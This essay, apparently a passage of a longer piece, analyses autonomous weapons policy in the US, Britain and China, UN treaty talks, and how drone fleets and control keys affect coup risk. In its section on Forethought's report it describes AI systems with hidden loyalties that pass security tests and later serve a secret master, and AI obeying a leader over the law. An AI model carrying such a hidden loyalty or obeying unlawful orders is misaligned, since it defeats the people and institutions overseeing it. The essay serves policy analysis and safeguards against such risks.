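The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems required designers to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers to unauthorised parties interfering with a weapon's operation, which covers more than taking control of it. Its definition of failure includes cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys.

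The Pentagon accepts much of the argument that autonomous weapons are insecure, but its remedies don't require a person to approve each attack. They include protection against tampering, cybersecurity, tests against an enemy who adapts, monitoring after delivery, and a clear way for operators to switch functions off. A weapon that can't finish its attack within the intended time and area must also stop or ask an operator for further input.

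The directive also calls for designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level, and it sets no numerical limit. Officials could approve the fleet if they thought a 1 in 1,000 chance of shared failure was worth taking.

Monitoring and testing can replace approval only if someone does them. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Officials from four said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. The division that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its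 ten authorised posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

### Whether the directive changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 text. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave it 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. In late July, Tan said the work was still in progress. As of early December, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version, so there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has finished the revision. By law, the defence secretary must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, so some legislators may know more.

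The memorandum gives some idea of what a new text might contain. Trump wants to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Having a human on the loop would meet that definition.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has moved the same way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a version that officials approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also says US forces may need "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future wars and the progress of rivals' AI. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg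 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the doctrine is about the future and the official meant the present.

Some members of Congress want firmer limits. In a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) gave one of the clearest official statements of the security argument. American forces depend on bases in other countries. If an American autonomous weapon killed local civilians, the host government might close a base or forbid military flights. An enemy would therefore have a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, and corrupting one drone out of 10,000 could be enough.

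Gallego asked how a revised directive would prevent this, and worried that it might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' judgment. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. But the House of Representatives' version of the bill is sparser and the path to final passage is uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

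### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that a four-star officer will lead it, the same rank that leads existing regional commands such as the one for the Pacific.

The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial operational capability, the point at which it can begin work, by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a full command, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support there as doubtful. The officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could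 delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass a law.

The command's approved mission, despite its name, is to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities" at scale, which would include drones that people steer. Its creation doesn't commit the United States to removing operators, but it shows that the Pentagon doesn't regard large drone fleets as impractical. A plan for a headquarters is still much weaker evidence than a working fleet would be.

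### Britain and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But it argues that requiring real-time human supervision could needlessly limit some systems. It gives the example of a ship that may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles before a person can react. People would then exercise control earlier, by designing the system and setting its limits. Britain's reason for removing the person at the moment of firing is speed, as it was for Phalanx.

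Chinese specialists have written more openly about distrust. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war. The specialists worried about poor data, inadequate testing, networks open to attack, and AI systems that commanders could not trust. Similar fears underlie the argument from shared failure. However, the articles are professional debate and do not bind the armed forces.

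China's leaders also have a political reason for caution. The People's Liberation Army serves the Communist Party, which insists on absolute leadership over it. A weapon that an outsider could take over would threaten that leadership, but an officer with other loyalties could threaten it too. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make decisions. If China's leaders distrust both their software and their officers, they could choose either more automation or less.

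In papers for United Nations talks, China has proposed banning only autonomous weapons that meet all of several strict criteria, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it keeps learning by itself. The ban would not cover a drone with an abort button, even if nobody approved its targets.

### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

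The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states agreed to spend two years working out an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference settled on "develop".

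About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. All three have large or advanced drone forces. If they believed that hacking made autonomous fleets useless, they would lose little from a ban, so their opposition suggests that they expect such weapons to be worth having. They might also oppose a treaty because they doubt that others would obey it.

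Supporters of a treaty mostly give humanitarian and legal reasons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. An easily deceived weapon could count as unpredictable, but the campaign for human control does not depend on fleets being easy to hack.

### Soldiers who can refuse

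Governments also use armed forces at home, where a ruler may have different reasons for wanting or avoiding human control. Soldiers can refuse orders, and a ruler has to take that into account even though refusal doesn't always stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. Xu went to prison, and the army went in under other officers. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

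Soldiers can also follow a rival instead of their ruler. In June 2023, fighters from the Russian mercenary company Wagner seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove most of the way to Moscow. A ruler who fears a similar mutiny might prefer autonomous drones, unless a rival could take control of the whole fleet by stealing one cryptographic key.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines how a small group could use AI to take power. Three of its routes matter for drone fleets:

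- *Open loyalty to a leader*, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. A head of state demands that military machines obey the head of state personally. In one scenario, developers train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.
- *Secret loyalty*. Someone builds machines that pass their security tests and later serve a hidden master. Forethought worries most about the head of an AI company who has replaced the staff with obedient AI systems. Those systems could pass the hidden loyalty to each new generation until one controls weapons.
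- *Seizure by hacking*. A group with better AI than anyone else breaks into machines that the army already uses. It may not need all of them, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

Forethought expects armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but thinks competition could easily rush them into adopting these systems without adequate safeguards. An army that fears falling behind a rival may skip the tests that would reveal a hidden loyalty. This contradicts the prediction that insecurity will keep humans in control, because armies could remove them while the systems are still insecure.

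The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking, and it describes scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Secret loyalty in its full form requires software that can judge when to betray its owner, but open loyalty requires much less. A simple drone that attacks wherever a valid order sends it already obeys whoever holds the key, and it cannot tell whether an order is lawful.

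### The people a fleet still needs

The best reply to these fears is that drones need people to store them, charge their batteries, attach warheads and carry them to a launch site. If a crew of six can launch ten drones a day, a ruler would need 6,000 people to launch 10,000 in one day, not many fewer than in an army of 10,000. At the ratio in the OFFSET trial, about 13 robots per person, the number would fall to about 770.

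Even 770 people could leak the plan, or delay or sabotage the launch. But they may know less than soldiers do about the operation, because a soldier outside a parliament can recognize the building, while a technician loading a drone may believe it is for an exercise. If crews had armed the fleet beforehand and stored it in launch containers, the ruler might need only a handful of accomplices on the day.

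After using up 10,000 single-use drones, a ruler would again depend on people and have to persuade factories and crews to supply more. These drones also can't arrest a minister, guard a television station or collect taxes. Forethought answers that advanced AI and robots could eventually do such work too. That would weaken the argument that rulers need people, but the drones of 2026 are far from capable of it.

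A fleet could still decide a coup without firing. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win. If a general appears to command thousands of drones, other officers may give in before finding out how many are ready to fly.

### Soldiers, one key or several

Suppose a ruler can have one of three forces. The first is 10,000 soldiers in 20 battalions. The second is 10,000 drones controlled with a single key in the ruler's office. The third is 10,000 drones controlled with keys held by the ruler's office, the defence ministry, the general staff, the parliament and the supreme court.

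The third force's drones might attack only when any three of the five institutions agree, or each institution might command 2,000 drones of its own.

| Force | A rival wins over one battalion or steals one key | The ruler gives an unlawful order | An enemy cuts off one command post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 soldiers | The rival gains about 500 soldiers | Some may refuse | The other battalions can fight |
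| Drones under one key | The rival gains 10,000 drones | All obey | No drones can attack, if the post holds the key |
| Drones needing three of five keys | The rival gains none | They attack only if two other institutions agree | All can still attack |
| Five separate fleets | The rival gains 2,000 drones | The ruler's 2,000 obey | The other 8,000 can attack |

Suppose a rival has a 1 percent chance each year of corrupting or robbing any one office. If one office holds the only key, the rival has the same chance of taking the whole fleet. If the drones need three of five keys, each held by a different office, and the risks to the offices are independent, the chance drops to about 1 in 100,000. If five institutions each control a separate fleet instead, the chance that the rival gets at least one rises to nearly 5 percent. The other four institutions could then fight back, but 2,000 drones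 may be enough for a coup if those institutions hesitate.

Requiring more keys makes the fleet harder to steal but also easier to paralyse. If each office has a 10 percent chance of being out of contact in a crisis, a fleet under one key fails to respond 10 percent of the time. If all five offices must agree, it fails about 41 percent of the time, but if any three of the five are enough, it fails only about 0.9 percent of the time. Nuclear locks pose the same "always/never" problem, except that here the lock might also have to stop the ruler.

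These calculations assume that the institutions are independent, but a ruler can undermine their independence without changing the software. A ruler who appoints and dismisses the defence minister and the chief of the general staff effectively holds three keys. The fleet is as hard for a foreign enemy to steal as before, but parliament and the court can no longer prevent an unlawful attack.

Rulers who mainly feared foreign hackers or an ambitious general would probably choose shared keys, while those who mainly feared disobedience would choose the single key and guard it closely. Rulers already make similar choices with soldiers. James Quinlivan's article *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how several Middle Eastern governments built parallel armed forces to watch the regular army. Separate drone fleets could serve the same purpose, but would find it harder to fight a foreign enemy together.

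Requiring human approval for drone attacks might prevent mistaken attacks on friendly trucks and still give the public little protection against a ruler. If 200 operators must approve the attacks of 10,000 drones, a ruler who gives an unlawful order needs the cooperation of those 200 and the ground crews, instead of thousands of soldiers. The ruler could choose the 200 operators for loyalty and pay them well.

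### When security protects the ruler

Forethought proposes several safeguards. AI developers should write rules against helping with a coup, and independent groups should test whether systems follow them. Auditors should search models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and computer security should be strong enough to stop senior executives from adding one. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

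Some of these measures also protect against foreign enemies. Using several suppliers makes a fleet less uniform, and careful audits might catch a spy's tampering. Some also conflict with ordinary security. Auditors need access to the software, and an enemy could bribe anyone who has it. If parliament holds a code that grounds the fleet, an enemy who steals the code can ground it on the first day of a war. Signed updates stop saboteurs from changing the drones, but they also stop an engineer from disabling a fleet that a president has turned on the capital.

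The same conflict appears in current American policy. Forethought counts technically enforced terms of service among the few safeguards that a leader could not remove alone, because the supplier's system would block a forbidden use whatever the leader ordered. Three months after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Trump's memorandum required officials to ensure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. This makes sense to a commander, because an enemy might exploit a built-in off switch or the company might use it during a battle, but it also rules out the kind of check that Forethought wants.

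Timing could ease the conflict. Commanders need to order an attack within minutes, but parliament's check could work more slowly. For example, the drones could stay armed for only 30 days unless parliament renewed their authorisation. To ground the fleet, an enemy would then have to silence parliament for up to a month instead of jamming one message. But a ruler who turned against parliament just after a renewal would have a working fleet for nearly a month. Cutting the period to a day would reduce that danger, but an enemy would then have to silence parliament for at most a day.
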